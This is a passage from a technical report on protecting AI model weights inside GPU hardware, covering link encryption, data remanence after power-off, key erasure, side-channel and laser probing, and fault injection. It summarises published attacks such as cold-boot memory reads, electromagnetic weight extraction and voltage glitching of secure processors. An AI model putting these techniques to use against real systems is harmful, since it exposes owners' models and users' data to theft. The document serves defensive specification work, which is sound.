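| One for each pair of GPUs and direction | 5,112 | That GPU's own traffic |
| One for each sending GPU | 72 | Everything sent by the GPUs it receives from |
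| One for each wire connection and direction, hop by hop | 5,184 | A GPU's own traffic, or a thirty-sixth of the rack's if the chip is a switch |

Petrie and Aarne propose one key per sender, because AI programs often send the same data to many GPUs, and with a single key the sender encrypts it only once. Each GPU creates a random session key and sends it, encrypted, to the GPUs on an approved list. But every recipient holds the sender's key, so a compromised recipient could read and forge that sender's messages. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a hash of what they have sent, with a private key that no recipient has.

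A repeated nonce does more damage in AES-GCM than the pad reuse described earlier. Petrie and Aarne warn that a single repeat could reveal the secret key. More precisely, it can reveal the part of the key material that produces the MACs, which lets an attacker forge messages. Giving each sender its own key makes repeats easy to avoid, because only one chip keeps the nonce counter for each key. If a whole rack shared one key, each GPU would need its own reserved range of nonces.

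Counters have to be wide at these speeds. A Rubin GPU sending 1.5 TB/s in 256-byte packets would use up a 32-bit counter in 0.7 seconds, while a 64-bit counter would last a century. The GPU would reach the 2⁻³² threshold used earlier for HBM keys in about 70 minutes, so hourly key replacement is enough. Resets are another risk, because a counter that restarts from zero must never be used with its old key. NVIDIA's guide describes a suitable rule, in which the keys disappear when the driver shuts down its session and the GPU cannot start a new session until a reset has erased its memory.

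### Links between racks

Traffic between racks leaves through network cards. NVIDIA's ConnectX-9 cards for Rubin can encrypt it with IPsec or PSP, two protocols for protecting network packets. This protects the data as it crosses cables and network switches, which may belong to another company or connect distant sites.

If the network card does the encrypting, the data is plaintext inside it. The card is then another chip that holds keys, runs firmware and needs attestation, and the PCIe connection between it and the GPU needs IDE. NVIDIA says its attestation service covers the network cards in a Rubin rack. If the GPU encrypted the data first, the card would need no keys for it, but the GPU would have to manage keys for every distant GPU it exchanges data with. Petrie and Aarne favour the card because a company can replace network cards on servers it already owns, without waiting for a new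 GPU design.

### What an observer can still learn

Encryption hides the contents of messages but not their size, timing or direction. Every training step repeats the same sequence of exchanges, so an observer could estimate how many layers a model has and how its owner has divided it among GPUs. In a mixture-of-experts model, the destinations of messages could show which experts handle a request. Hop-by-hop encryption can hide a message's final destination from someone tapping the wires, but not from the switch.

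Sending dummy data at a constant rate would hide these patterns, but it would use extra power and link capacity. That is probably not worthwhile if the goal is only to protect weights, since the patterns don't contain any weights. It might be worthwhile for a developer that treats its architecture as a secret.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues covers interconnects under control SC-8(1). The NIST control with that number requires cryptography that prevents disclosure, detects changes, or both. The draft also aims to prevent sabotage, so a specification should require both protections on every link. Hopper's eight-GPU mode does not meet that requirement because its NVLink traffic is plaintext. Blackwell can meet it for NVLink and PCIe data inside one server if NVLink encryption is turned on in the driver.

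A Rubin rack with hop-by-hop encryption could also satisfy SC-8(1), since every wire would carry ciphertext. But the tamper protection that SR-9 requires would then have to cover all 36 switch chips and any network card that encrypts for the GPUs.

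## Erasing keys and memory so that nothing survives power-off

Link encryption protects data moving between chips, but during inference the weights also sit in HBM for weeks, and they do not disappear immediately when the power is cut.

The charge in a DRAM cell's capacitor leaks, so the controller refreshes it every 32 or 64 milliseconds, frequently enough to preserve data in the leakiest cells. Most cells hold their data much longer without a refresh, according to *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023). *Errors in Flash-Memory-Based Solid-State Drives* (2017) describes how retention time falls exponentially as a chip warms. A hot chip may therefore lose its contents almost immediately after power-off, while a chilled one keeps them for hours. This persistence is called data remanence. In a cold-boot attack, someone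 cuts the power or restarts the machine and reads the remaining data before it fades.

### How long ordinary memory keeps its data

In *Lest We Remember* (2008), Halderman, Schoen and colleagues tested the memory of six computers dating from 1999 to 2007 and showed that data can survive power-off. Later researchers repeated the work on denser memory.

| Test | Memory | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
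| Halderman and colleagues | Six older computers | 25 to 44 °C | Everything lost after 2.5 to 35 seconds |
| Halderman and colleagues | Four of the six | −50 °C | At least 99.9% of bits correct after a minute |
| Halderman and colleagues | The oldest of the six | Liquid nitrogen | 0.17% of bits wrong after an hour |
| Yitbarek, Aga and colleagues (2017), in *Cold Boot Attacks are Still Hot* | Five DDR3 and two DDR4 modules | Normal temperature | A significant share lost within 3 seconds |
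| Yitbarek and colleagues | The same seven | −25 °C | 90–99% kept during a 5-second move to another computer |

If 0.1% of the bits in a copied model are wrong, about 0.4% of its four-bit weights change, and the model might still work. If 10% are wrong, about a third of the weights change, and the copy is probably worthless. A key must be exactly right, but software usually stores an AES key together with the round keys computed from it, which occupy 240 bytes for AES-256. Halderman and colleagues used that redundancy to rebuild nearly any 128-bit key within seconds, even when 10% of the bits had decayed.

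Memory cells also decay in a predictable direction, each drifting towards 0 or 1 depending on its wiring. In a region where cells drift to 0, a remaining 1 is almost certainly genuine, so a decayed copy holds more information than a copy with the same number of random errors.

Intel's DDR3 and DDR4 memory controllers scramble data by combining it with a pseudo-random pattern, originally to reduce electrical noise. Bauer, Gruhn and Freiling (*Lest We Forget*, 2016) fully reversed the DDR3 scrambling using at most 128 bytes of known data, then reduced that to 50 bytes. The DDR4 version used 4,096 patterns per memory channel, up from 16 in DDR3. Yitbarek and colleagues recovered all of them from less than 16 MB of copied memory and then extracted a disk-encryption key. Describing HBM as "scrambled" is therefore not a claim of meaningful protection. Yitbarek and colleagues also found that a proper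 cipher could replace the scrambler without slowing memory reads.

### Estimating the time for HBM

None of these studies tested HBM, so its retention time after power-off has to be estimated from other types of memory.

HBM runs hot, which helps the defender because warm memory loses its data sooner after power-off. Engineers often assume that retention time halves for every 10 °C of warming. By that rule, if the memory in the 2008 tests lost everything after 2.5 to 35 seconds at about 45 °C, it would have lasted roughly 0.2 to 2 seconds at 85 °C. Halderman and colleagues found that denser memory tended to fade faster, which suggests that HBM would lose its data even sooner. Yitbarek and colleagues expect that trend to have a limit, because manufacturers cannot keep shrinking the capacitors without making memory unreliable.

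However, the stack cools once the GPU stops working because the cold plate above it keeps removing heat, and every 10 °C drop doubles the remaining retention time. An attacker who controls the cooling system could also idle the GPU and chill it before cutting the power. A specification should therefore assume that data in HBM survives power-off for at least several seconds, or for minutes if the attacker can chill the GPU first.

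### Routes to leftover data

An attacker can pull an ordinary memory module out of its socket and move it to another computer, but an HBM stack has no socket, so the attacker has to use harder methods.

The first attack is to restart the GPU with firmware that reads the old contents of memory. *DeepFreeze* (2021), a study of recovering machine-learning models from a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, points out that when memory sits in the chip package, an attacker can exploit a weak boot sequence instead of removing the memory. This takes little equipment, but the GPU can prevent it by running only signed firmware and blocking access to memory until it has overwritten the contents. Nertney presents such a lock on the H100 as a defence against cold boot, but describes it only for the reset that switches confidential mode on or off. A buyer should ask whether the lock also engages at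 every power-up. The hardware should engage it before any firmware runs, because otherwise a flaw in old but validly signed firmware could expose the memory.

The second route is the direct-access test port on the HBM base die, which might allow someone to read the stack without the GPU. The evidence shows only that such ports exist. Whether anyone can reach them on a finished accelerator depends on how the manufacturer wired the package. NVIDIA says confidential mode disables the GPU's JTAG port, but that port is on a different chip, so the HBM port could still be reachable.

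The third is to take the package apart in a laboratory. Yitbarek and colleagues note that soldering memory to a circuit board slows an attacker but does not stop them. But common lead-free solder melts at about 220 °C, and if the 10-degree rule held that far, the data would last well under a millisecond at that temperature. The buyers in China who desolder HBM stacks to reuse them would therefore get working memory without the original data. To keep the data, a laboratory would have to chill the package and then either separate the stack without heat or make contact with its wires in place.

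A thief might also keep the memory powered. In *Warm-Boot Attack on Modern DRAMs* (2023), Jiang, Wang and colleagues connected laptop DDR4 modules to an external power supply before unplugging them at room temperature. Between 12% and 76% of the data remained, depending on the module. They also reported 94%, but that figure is less relevant because they wrote the test data only to cells they already knew would retain it, and an attacker cannot choose where a victim's data goes. HBM draws its power through contacts on the underside of the package, so a thief may be able to keep a stack powered without opening the package. DRAM can also refresh itself in a low-power mode, keeping all its data for as long as its supply lasts.

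All of these routes are harder than attacking the server's own memory. If a service moves weights or KV caches to the replaceable modules beside a Vera CPU, a thief can unplug and chill them much as the researchers did. Only strong encryption with a key that stays in the CPU would then protect the data.

### Overwriting memory or destroying a key

At 20 TB/s, overwriting Rubin's 288 GB takes 14.4 milliseconds. The GPU could do this at every reset, but it needs power and working, trusted firmware the whole time. If the power fails after 5 milliseconds, about two thirds of the weights remain.

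Backup power could let the GPU finish overwriting its memory after the main supply is cut. Writing 2.3 trillion bits at 4 picojoules each takes about 9 joules, or up to 33 joules if the whole GPU draws its 2.3 kW limit during the write. Capacitors on the board could supply that, though they would take up space. An attacker who can reach the board could disconnect them first.

If the HBM holds ciphertext, the chip only has to destroy a 256-bit key. This can take one clock cycle, compared with about 22 million for overwriting the memory, and uses almost no energy. The encrypted weights stay in the cells, but a thief who cools the memory and copies them can't decrypt them.

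| | Overwriting HBM | Destroying the key |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14.4 milliseconds | About a nanosecond |
| Energy | 9 to 33 joules | Far less than a microjoule |
| What must still work | GPU, memory, power and firmware | The key registers and their clearing circuit |
| If someone interrupts it | Part of the model survives | Data is safe once the key is gone |
| Works on a GPU with plaintext HBM | Yes | No |

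The key is stored in many places. If each of Rubin's 256 memory channels keeps its own copy of the AES-256 round keys, the copies take up about 61 KB of registers across two dies, or twice that with XTS, which uses two keys. One shared signal should clear every copy at once. Plaintext in the caches and compute cores must be cleared separately, because destroying the HBM key doesn't erase it.

*CODIC* (2021) proposes DRAM that destroys its own contents whenever it powers on, without help from the memory controller. In an HBM stack, this would defeat an attacker who removed the stack and powered it up elsewhere. It would not stop an attacker who kept the stack powered, and the buyer would have to trust the memory maker to build the feature correctly.

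### When the erasure does not run

Key registers lose their contents without power, but not necessarily at once. Halderman and colleagues cite earlier work that found significant data retention in static RAM, the type of memory used inside processors, even at room temperature. A chip should therefore actively clear its keys, and an attacker will try to prevent that.

*Chypothermia* (Khojasteh Dana, Butler and colleagues, 2026) blocked erasure by cooling FPGAs, chips whose circuits a user can reconfigure, made in 28 nm and 16 nm processes. In liquid nitrogen, the circuits that generate the clock failed while the registers kept their data, so the erasure never ran. Because temperature sensors can detect such extreme cold, the researchers also combined milder cold, above −40 °C, with a sudden drop in supply voltage that freezes the chip's state. On an FPGA version of OpenTitan, an open-source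 root of trust, this attack evaded a recent clock sensor and prevented the erasure of the keys.

They have not shown this on a GPU, where it would be harder. They removed the fan and heatsink from one board to expose the chip, and almost all the capacitors from another board's core supply. A GPU is a larger chip, sits under a cold plate, and produces far more heat, although much less when idle.

The result undermines any design whose erasure logic needs a running clock. The clearing circuit should act without waiting for a clock edge, and the registers should clear themselves when the supply voltage falls. The sensors that trigger erasure also have to keep working in the cold, so the researchers propose one that heats itself.

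### The life of a memory key

A memory key needs protection from the moment the chip creates it.

| Stage | What the design needs | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | A new random key from an on-chip generator at every boot and reset | The old key returns and decrypts whatever is still in HBM |
| Storage | Volatile registers that firmware cannot read | A software flaw or a crash report reveals the key |
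| Separation | One key for weights and another for changing data, with a separate set for each customer or job | One exposed key opens everything in memory |
| Rotation | Hourly replacement for changing data, as calculated earlier | Too much ciphertext accumulates under one key |
| Erasure | Automatic clearing on reset, power loss or a tamper alarm | An attacker who stops the software keeps the key |

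Memory keys should be generated randomly, unlike the H100's attestation key, which the same GPU with the same firmware derives again at each full reset. A repeatable key suits an identity, but a memory key derived this way would return after a power cut and could decrypt ciphertext that had not yet faded. Yitbarek and colleagues found a similar mistake in ordinary computers, where some manufacturers' startup firmware reused the same memory-scrambling patterns after a reboot.

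If each customer has a separate key, the operator doesn't have to wipe memory between customers. The GPU still has to write to each page before the new program reads it, because otherwise the program would read meaningless values or fail its MAC checks. During key rotation, the chip briefly holds both the old and new keys, and it has to erase the old one as soon as it has re-encrypted the last block.

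The HBM keys, their round keys, and the internal state of the random number generator should never leave the chip. Neither should the private identity key, which is permanent and so cannot be erased. Firmware should be able to make the hardware replace a memory key but should have no instruction that reads one.

If the storage key stays on the chip after the weights have loaded, a thief who recovers it can decrypt the copy of the weights on disk, even if the HBM key disappears immediately. The accelerator should erase the storage key after loading and request it again, with a new attestation, whenever the model needs to be reloaded.

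### What current GPUs document

The H100 stores plaintext in its HBM, so it can erase the data only by overwriting it. According to Nertney, the reset clears the registers and the on-chip SRAM as well as the HBM. Overwriting 80 GB at the H100's 3 TB/s would take at least 27 milliseconds. This protects one customer's data from the next customer, but it happens when the GPU restarts, so it does nothing against a thief who cuts the power and reads the memory by another route.

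In an NVIDIA paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the keys for the virtual machine's memory and the GPU's memory disappear when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets. On Hopper, destroying keys makes recorded PCIe traffic unreadable, but it does not cryptographically erase HBM, so the weights stored there are unchanged.

Gu and colleagues describe how the H100 clears memory while it is running. When a program frees pages that need erasing, the driver can send signed commands to the SEC2 processor, which overwrites them. The signatures stop the host from altering the commands, but the completion signals are not protected this way. If a false signal made the driver reuse a page before it was erased, the next program in the same virtual machine might find old data there, although the researchers do not report carrying out such an attack. A reset must also erase the startup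 secret behind the GPU's session keys, because anyone who recovered that secret could derive the keys again.

Leftover data has leaked between GPU users. In 2014, researchers in South Korea used images left in graphics memory to work out which web pages someone had visited. This was possible because the GPUs did not clear memory before giving it to another program. In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in GPUs from several makers, including AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. It let one program read what another had left in local memory, a small working store on the GPU die. The researchers used it to reconstruct a language model's answers to another user. NVIDIA said its GPUs were not affected.

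Neither attack needed physical access, cooling or a restart. HBM encryption with separate keys would have stopped the first kind of leak but not the second, because data in the GPU's local memory is already plaintext. An acceptance test should therefore have one program fill every kind of memory it can use, on and off the die, and then have a second program search for what remains.

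## Judging the threat from probing and side-channel measurement

Even with HBM and the links encrypted, the GPU computes on plaintext in its cores, registers and caches. The die must also hold the keys. The HBM key is in registers beside the encryption engines while the model runs, and the identity key is stored in the chip permanently. Someone with physical access can try to read the plaintext and keys with tools ranging from an antenna near the server to an ion beam that cuts into the die.

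### Collecting weights or stealing a key

Suppose HBM held plaintext and an attacker could tap its wires. A Rubin GPU has 16,384 data wires, 2,048 for each of its eight stacks. For a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per weight (1 TB), the table shows the most an attacker could obtain from each point of capture.

| Point of capture | Traffic at 19.2 TB/s | Memory behind it | Share of the model |
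|---|---|---|---|
| One wire | 1.2 GB/s | 18 MB | 0.002% |
| One channel, 64 wires | 75 GB/s | 1.1 GB | 0.1% |
| One stack, 2,048 wires | 2.4 TB/s | 36 GB | 3.6% |
| One GPU, 16,384 wires | 19.2 TB/s | 288 GB | 29% |

The obstacle to probing is the number of contacts. Capturing the whole model would require tapping about 57,000 wires across at least four GPUs. Time is not an obstacle, because a memory channel can deliver everything stored behind it in 15 milliseconds. If the operator spreads the model evenly over a 72-GPU rack, each GPU holds only 14 GB of it, and the attacker has to open 72 packages.

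A key is 32 bytes long, but the keys on a GPU are not equally useful to a thief.

| Stolen key | What it opens | What the thief still needs |
|---|---|---|
| HBM key | One GPU's memory, until the key changes | Ciphertext from that GPU's wires or cells |
| Storage key | The whole model | A copy of the encrypted file |
| Identity key | Whatever the key service releases to that GPU | A connection to the key service before the owner revokes the GPU |

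An attacker who steals the HBM key still has to tap the same 57,000 wires. Stealing the storage key or the identity key removes that need. If the accelerator erases the storage key after loading, as it should, the identity key becomes the best target because it never changes and survives a power cut.

The HBM key is lost when a GPU loses power, so a thief who takes an unpowered GPU to a laboratory can attack only the identity key. To reach the HBM key, an attacker has to work on the GPU in place while it is powered, or keep it powered while removing it. A large microscope is hard to bring into someone else's data centre, but an operator who has turned against the customer, or a state that controls the site, could install one.

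### Power and electromagnetic measurement

A transistor draws current when it switches, and the current creates a magnetic field. Both are stronger when more bits change at once, so an attacker can learn about the data by measuring the chip's power draw or the field, using a small coil held nearby for the latter.

For example, an attacker can recover an AES key this way. Early in the calculation, the circuit combines a known input byte x with a secret key byte k and looks up the result in a fixed table S, giving S(x ⊕ k). The attacker measures this step for many inputs, predicts how many bits of S(x ⊕ k) would be 1 for each of the 256 possible values of k, and keeps the value whose predictions best match the measurements. Because the attacker recovers each byte separately, a 32-byte key takes about 8,000 guesses instead of 2²⁵⁶.

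HBM encryption engines would give an attacker a lot to measure. The earlier calculation of how long one key can serve counted only writes, but the engine also runs AES on every read, and each run emits a signal. If a weights key stayed in use for weeks, an attacker could collect measurements the whole time, so side channels are a reason to replace that key regularly too.

Hundreds of AES pipelines running at once would partly mask each other's side-channel signals. If they all used the same key, however, an attacker who knew their inputs could add up the predicted signals for all of them. Giving each memory channel its own key would remove that advantage.

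### Recovering weights from small GPUs

The same method works on weights. The attacker guesses a weight, multiplies it by known inputs, and predicts how many bits will change in the register that holds the running sum. Researchers had already recovered a network's architecture, but not its weights, from a GPU's magnetic emissions, as in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021).

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered weights from two of NVIDIA's small Jetson computers. They extracted 9,564 parameters of an image-recognition network from the older Jetson Nano. This took ten days of recording, one or two days to align the recordings, and about six minutes of computing per weight. They extracted 316 parameters from the newer Jetson Orin Nano after about a day of recording and a day of alignment. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent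 physical access.

Those attacks targeted the GPU's general-purpose cores. Large models run mostly on Tensor Cores, which multiply matrices. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) attacked the Tensor Cores of a Jetson Orin Nano and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network. They modelled the power use of 32 threads together, because threads in such a group apply the same weights to different inputs. Most weights needed far fewer measurements than before, although the paper gives the average as 300,000 in one place and 100,000 in another. When they combined three such signals, one weight needed only about 10,000.

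The equipment was a fine probe, an amplifier and a laboratory oscilloscope, which probably cost tens of thousands of dollars in total. A university or a criminal group could afford that.

*Kraken* also reports an attack from a distance. With an antenna behind glass, 100 cm away, and a software-defined radio, the researchers recorded an RTX 4090, a large consumer GPU, while it ran a one-billion-parameter Llama model. They assumed that the attacker already knew seven weights in a group, and searched 5,106 candidates for the eighth. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first in one of three tests and fifth and twelfth in the others. The researchers say that this attack is not yet practical and that metal shielding would stop it. In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues already call for shielded racks around machines that process protected models.

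Cost and input are both obstacles to extending these results to a frontier model. At five minutes per weight, a trillion weights would take about 83 billion GPU-hours, or roughly $170 billion at $2 an hour. The most capable attacker RAND considers has a budget of up to $1 billion. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the code was written for research, the work divides easily among machines, and a four-bit weight has only 16 possible values. *BarraCUDA* says that extracting a full model was beyond the researchers' computing resources but not beyond those of a "well-founded commercial or state attacker", though that model had only millions of parameters.

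Money helps less with the input problem, because the attacker has to know the numbers that each weight multiplies. In the Tensor Core attack, the researchers set three of every four inputs to zero so that each result depended on a single weight. An attacker can't do this from outside a language model, because the model turns each word into a fixed list of numbers before the first multiplication. Without that control, one register mixes eight weights, and guessing them together would mean trying 2¹²⁸ combinations. Holding the other inputs constant reduces this to at most 2⁴⁴ guesses per weight, but the researchers suggest that this might require forcing values inside the chip with a laser, which they say may be impractical.

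Deeper layers are harder to attack because the attacker needs nearly all the first layer's weights to predict what the second computes, and errors accumulate with each layer. A production server also processes many customers' requests together, so most of the inputs come from other people, whereas in the RTX 4090 test the researchers filled the whole batch with copies of one input.

Companies that adapt a published model are much more exposed. They often train only a small set of added weights, with a method called LoRA, so the attacker already has the rest of the model.

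User data leaks more easily than weights. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues held a coil under a Raspberry Pi 5 that was running a one-billion-parameter model on its CPU (*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, 2026). They identified which of 50 sensitive words the model was producing with 97.2% accuracy, and could also reconstruct the general meaning of prompts. They first needed 120,750 recordings, and used about 70% of them to train the recognition software. For words outside the training set, the correct word typically ranked 54th among 128,000 possibilities.

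The wider form of this attack requires a table from the model, which is public for Llama but secret for a frontier model. The attack is therefore mainly a threat to users' privacy, or a tool for someone who already has the weights. It also matters to AI developers. The SL5 draft lists model outputs among the things to protect because a rival could use them to train a copy.

### Contact with wires inside the package

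A probe that touches a wire reads its voltage directly, so the attacker doesn't need statistical analysis. On a server memory slot, an attacker can do this with a cheap bus-tapping board. Inside a GPU package, the contacts between the dies and the silicon interposer are 30 to 60 micrometres apart, according to *HexaMesh* (2022), and most lie beneath the dies. Any metal the attacker adds to a wire also slows the signal on it, and each HBM4 wire in a Rubin GPU carries more than nine billion bits a second.

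No one appears to have published a demonstration of reading HBM traffic inside a working package. For stealing plaintext weights in bulk, the scale estimate above supports Semiconductor Engineering's view that probing HBM directly is impractical. If the encryption is deterministic, an attacker could still find it worthwhile to tap a few well-chosen wires and match repeated ciphertexts.

Some probing methods need no contact. *Evaluating Vulnerability of Chiplet-Based Systems to Contactless Probing Techniques* (2024) describes security as an afterthought in the design of chiplets, the separate dies that share a package. It notes that the connections between chiplets use shielded wiring, which should hinder an eavesdropper, but also send a clock signal along with the data, which would help the eavesdropper work out when to read each bit.

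One of the dies could also act as the probe. In *Spying Across Chiplets*, Di Natale, Rabache and colleagues (2026) examined whether a die could use its communication antenna to pick up its neighbour's activity. They simulated a small piece of AES in an old 130 nm process and modelled how its current would affect the die with the antenna. They conclude that the captured signal reveals information about the neighbour's work.

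A simulation of a single key byte is far from an attack on a GPU, but the idea suits a supply-chain attacker. An HBM base die already sits next to the GPU in the package, and Samsung proposes using some of its spare room for sensors. An altered stack might therefore be able to measure the GPU's encryption engines without anyone opening the package. This is an inference from the layout, and nobody has demonstrated it. If HBM is encrypted, such a stack would be well placed to attack the HBM key, because it would already receive the ciphertext that the key decrypts.

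### Reading stored bits with a laser

Silicon is transparent to infrared light with a wavelength above about one micrometre. Engineers use this to debug chips without physical contact. They shine a laser through the back of the die onto the transistors and study the reflection, which changes slightly with the voltage.

Ordinary optical probing finds signals that switch, but *laser logic state imaging* can also read bits that aren't changing. The operator makes the supply voltage ripple at a known frequency. Transistors that are on reflect light with the same ripple, while those that are off give almost no signal. One scan over a group of registers can show all their contents. *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) notes that researchers have read the SRAM of a microcontroller and the registers of an FPGA this way.

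*Thermal laser stimulation* heats part of a memory cell with a laser, creating a tiny voltage that changes the current the chip draws by an amount that depends on the stored bit. *Evaluation of Low-Cost Thermal Laser Stimulation for Data Extraction and Key Readout* (2020) describes locating the battery-backed memory that holds an FPGA's decryption key and concludes that the setup could extract the key within minutes. Battery-backed storage is attractive for an identity key because a tamper alarm can erase it, which is impossible with a fuse, but a designer who chooses it also has to keep lasers away from it.

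Normally the attacker has to stop the chip's clock so that the data stays still during the scan, and sensors can detect this. In *Chypnosis*, Mitard, Monfared and colleagues (2025) got around this defense on 28 nm FPGAs by suddenly lowering the core voltage from 1 volt to as little as 0.555 volts, which stopped switching but left the register contents intact. The clock sensors detected the stop, but the circuit that should have overwritten the secrets no longer worked. The researchers then recovered the secret bits with laser imaging. On a second FPGA they used impedance analysis, which sends radio-frequency signals into the power supply and measures how the stored data changes their reflection. The cooling attack on an open-source root of trust, described earlier, builds on this work.

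A key that stays in a GPU register for hours gives an attacker a fixed value to measure, whether or not the clock is running. The 2021 study makes this point about chips that need a key constantly to work, as an HBM encryption engine does. The engine's keys stay in place when the GPU is idle and producing much less heat.

Semiconductor Engineering advises chip designers to keep keys in on-die SRAM, away from external buses. This protects the keys from bus-tapping boards, but an attacker can still read SRAM with a laser. Masking, which splits a secret into random parts, also helps less against lasers than against power measurement. Its security proofs usually assume that an attacker sees only a few signals at a time. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (2020) questions that assumption because one laser image can capture every part at once.

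### Cutting into the circuit

A focused ion beam can remove material from a chip and deposit new metal within a fraction of a micrometre of a chosen spot. Engineers use it to repair prototypes. An attacker can use it to disconnect a sensor, or to expose an internal wire and attach a contact for a probe needle. The attack requires a machine that can cost more than a million dollars and someone who knows which of the chip's billions of wires to reach.

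Researchers have long used this method on smart cards and other small security chips made in old processes. They have also used ion beams to help read one-time-programmable memory, including that of a 40 nm microcontroller in work published in 2025. No one has published a comparable result on a leading-edge GPU. A single mistake can destroy the chip, so the method suits an attacker who has several identical GPUs to practise on. It also suits stealing the identity key, because the attacker needs to succeed on only one GPU that the key service still trusts.

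### From test chips to a data-centre GPU

Rubin differs from the devices in these experiments in almost every respect that matters to a measurement.

| | Jetson Orin Nano | RTX 4090 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming multiprocessors | 8 | 128 | 224 |
| Power limit | Up to 25 W | 450 W | 2,300 W |
| Process | 8 nm | 5 nm class | 3 nm |
| Above the die | Bare silicon under a small cooler | Heatsink and fans | Liquid-cooled plate |
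| Best published result | All weights of one small layer | One weight, with its neighbours known | None |

Each added multiprocessor is another source of noise. *BarraCUDA* predicts that an attacker on a large GPU would scan every multiprocessor and perhaps use several probes at once, which makes the attack harder but not impossible. Close measurement also requires getting past the cooling, and *Kraken* warns that even on the RTX 4090 this could overheat the GPU and stop the attack. A chip could also be designed to detect such tampering. Mosavirik and Tajik programmed the configurable logic of a commercial 16 nm AMD chip to monitor the chip's power supply, whose electrical behaviour changes when someone tampers with the fan or heat spreader.

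Small transistors also make laser attacks harder. The best lens in the *Chypnosis* setup would resolve about 0.9 micrometres. At Rubin's average density, a spot that size covers around 120 transistors, compared with fewer than ten in a typical 28 nm chip. A lens pressed against the silicon can sharpen the image by up to about 3.5 times, leaving around ten transistors in each spot. That is too blurred to read a bit directly, but it may be enough to tell two known patterns apart. Redundancy would help the attacker, as it helped the cold-boot researchers, because the round keys and any copies in other memory channels could be used to correct many misread bits.

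The packaging of modern GPUs also helps the attacker. GPU makers mount the dies face down, a design called flip-chip, so the wiring faces the package and the back of the silicon faces the cooler. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) points out that an attacker therefore doesn't have to polish the chip before using a laser. The microscopes are standard equipment in advanced failure-analysis laboratories, some of which rent out time on them. GPU makers have to debug their own chips, so some way to cool a powerful die while observing it must already exist.

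We can only infer what state laboratories can do in secret. The SL5 draft assumes their expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, which is sensible for planning but isn't evidence about any particular technique. Published research gives the assumption some support, since university groups with ordinary budgets have made steady progress on small chips using tools that industry had already built for itself. RAND's experts gave a top-priority state operation about even odds of succeeding with side channels.

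The evidence suggests that even a state is unlikely to steal a full frontier model through emissions alone. Stealing a single key with a laser or ion beam looks much more plausible if the attacker can work on the chip undisturbed. A specification should therefore count the places where keys exist, keep the identity key out of unprotected SRAM, and limit how often an unauthenticated party can make the chip use that key. It should also call for the vendor's laboratory results on the actual chip, because tests on an older process are a poor guide to its density or noise.

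### What back-side power delivery may change

Chips have traditionally received power and signals through the same side, leaving the back as plain silicon. Some newer processes move the power wiring to the back. Rubin's 3 nm process still delivers power from the front, so this change would matter only for later GPUs.

Metal on the back of a chip blocks the laser's path to the transistors. Tech Design Forum's *Backside metal defends against IR drop and side-channel attacks* describes research that several Japanese universities presented in December 2020. They found that putting power and ground wiring there can improve security as well as the stability of the power supply. The benefit is uncertain if the designers did not plan the wiring as a shield, because an attacker might use an ion beam to cut a window between the power lines. The lines might also emit a clearer signal because they would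 be nearer the surface.

Back-side power also blocks chip companies' view of the transistors, so they need new ways to find faults. Electronics360 lists acoustic microscopy, X-ray tomography and thermal imaging among the alternatives. These methods locate defects but do not yet read individual bits. Manufacturers will want tools that do, and an attacker could eventually buy or rent them. Buyers should treat back-side power as an extra obstacle to laser attacks, and still require the vendor to test key storage from both sides of the die.

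## Judging the threat from fault injection

An attacker with physical access to a running chip can disturb it as well as measure it. In fault injection, the attacker deliberately causes a brief error, for example by lowering the supply voltage for a moment, and exploits the chip's faulty behaviour. Software can also cause errors. In a Rowhammer attack, a program opens the same rows of DRAM so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip, and the attacker needs only permission to run code on the GPU.

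### What one error can do

Before a GPU runs firmware, its boot code checks that the firmware is genuine. Suppose the code stores the result as a number, where 0 means the check failed and any other value means it passed. If a voltage dip flips one bit of that 0, the failure becomes a pass and the GPU runs the attacker's firmware. An error that makes the processor skip the instruction acting on the result has the same effect.

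A fault can also expose a key. In the last round of AES, the circuit looks up each byte x in a fixed table S and XORs the result with a secret byte k, giving S(x) ⊕ k. If a fault forces x to zero, the output is S(0) ⊕ k, where S(0) is publicly known to be 63 in hexadecimal. An attacker who sees the output B1 then learns that k = B1 ⊕ 63 = D2. Real faults are less predictable, but cryptographers can recover whole keys by comparing a few correct outputs with faulty ones. To attack an HBM encryption engine this way, the attacker would also have to tap the ciphertext inside the package.

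Many chips read fuses at startup that mark them as finished products or engineering samples. Samples often allow debugging that is disabled in finished products. An error during this read could make a finished chip start up as a sample.

The root of trust makes most of these decisions and holds the identity key, so it is the natural target. The first code it runs is in read-only memory, which the manufacturer can't correct after sale. That code runs at a predictable moment, and an attacker can restart the chip and try again thousands of times. An attacker who controls the root of trust also gets around HBM encryption, because the encryption engines decrypt memory for any program that the GPU allows to read it.

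| Method | Cause of the error | Access needed | Obstacle on a data-centre GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | A short dip in the supply | Circuit board | Capacitors smooth the supply |
| Clock | A clock pulse that comes too early | Clock input on the board | The chip generates its fast clocks internally |
| Electromagnetic | A coil induces currents in the chip | Close to the package | Cold plate and heat spreader |
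| Laser | Light makes transistors conduct | Bare back of the die | Removing the cooling while the chip runs |

A laser is the most precise of these tools, but a fault attack can succeed without that precision. Voltage dips worked against AMD's server processors, even though a dip disturbs everything on the same supply.

### Glitching AMD's secure processor

Each AMD Epyc CPU contains a small security processor that manages the keys for SEV, AMD's protection for virtual machines. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) briefly lowered that processor's supply voltage while its boot code was checking AMD's public key. When the glitch worked, the processor accepted the researchers' key instead and ran any firmware they had signed. Their equipment cost about $42, for a $30 microcontroller board and a $12 flash programmer. The board fits inside a server case, and the attack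 does not require opening the CPU package.

Most attempts failed, but each took only 3.14 seconds.

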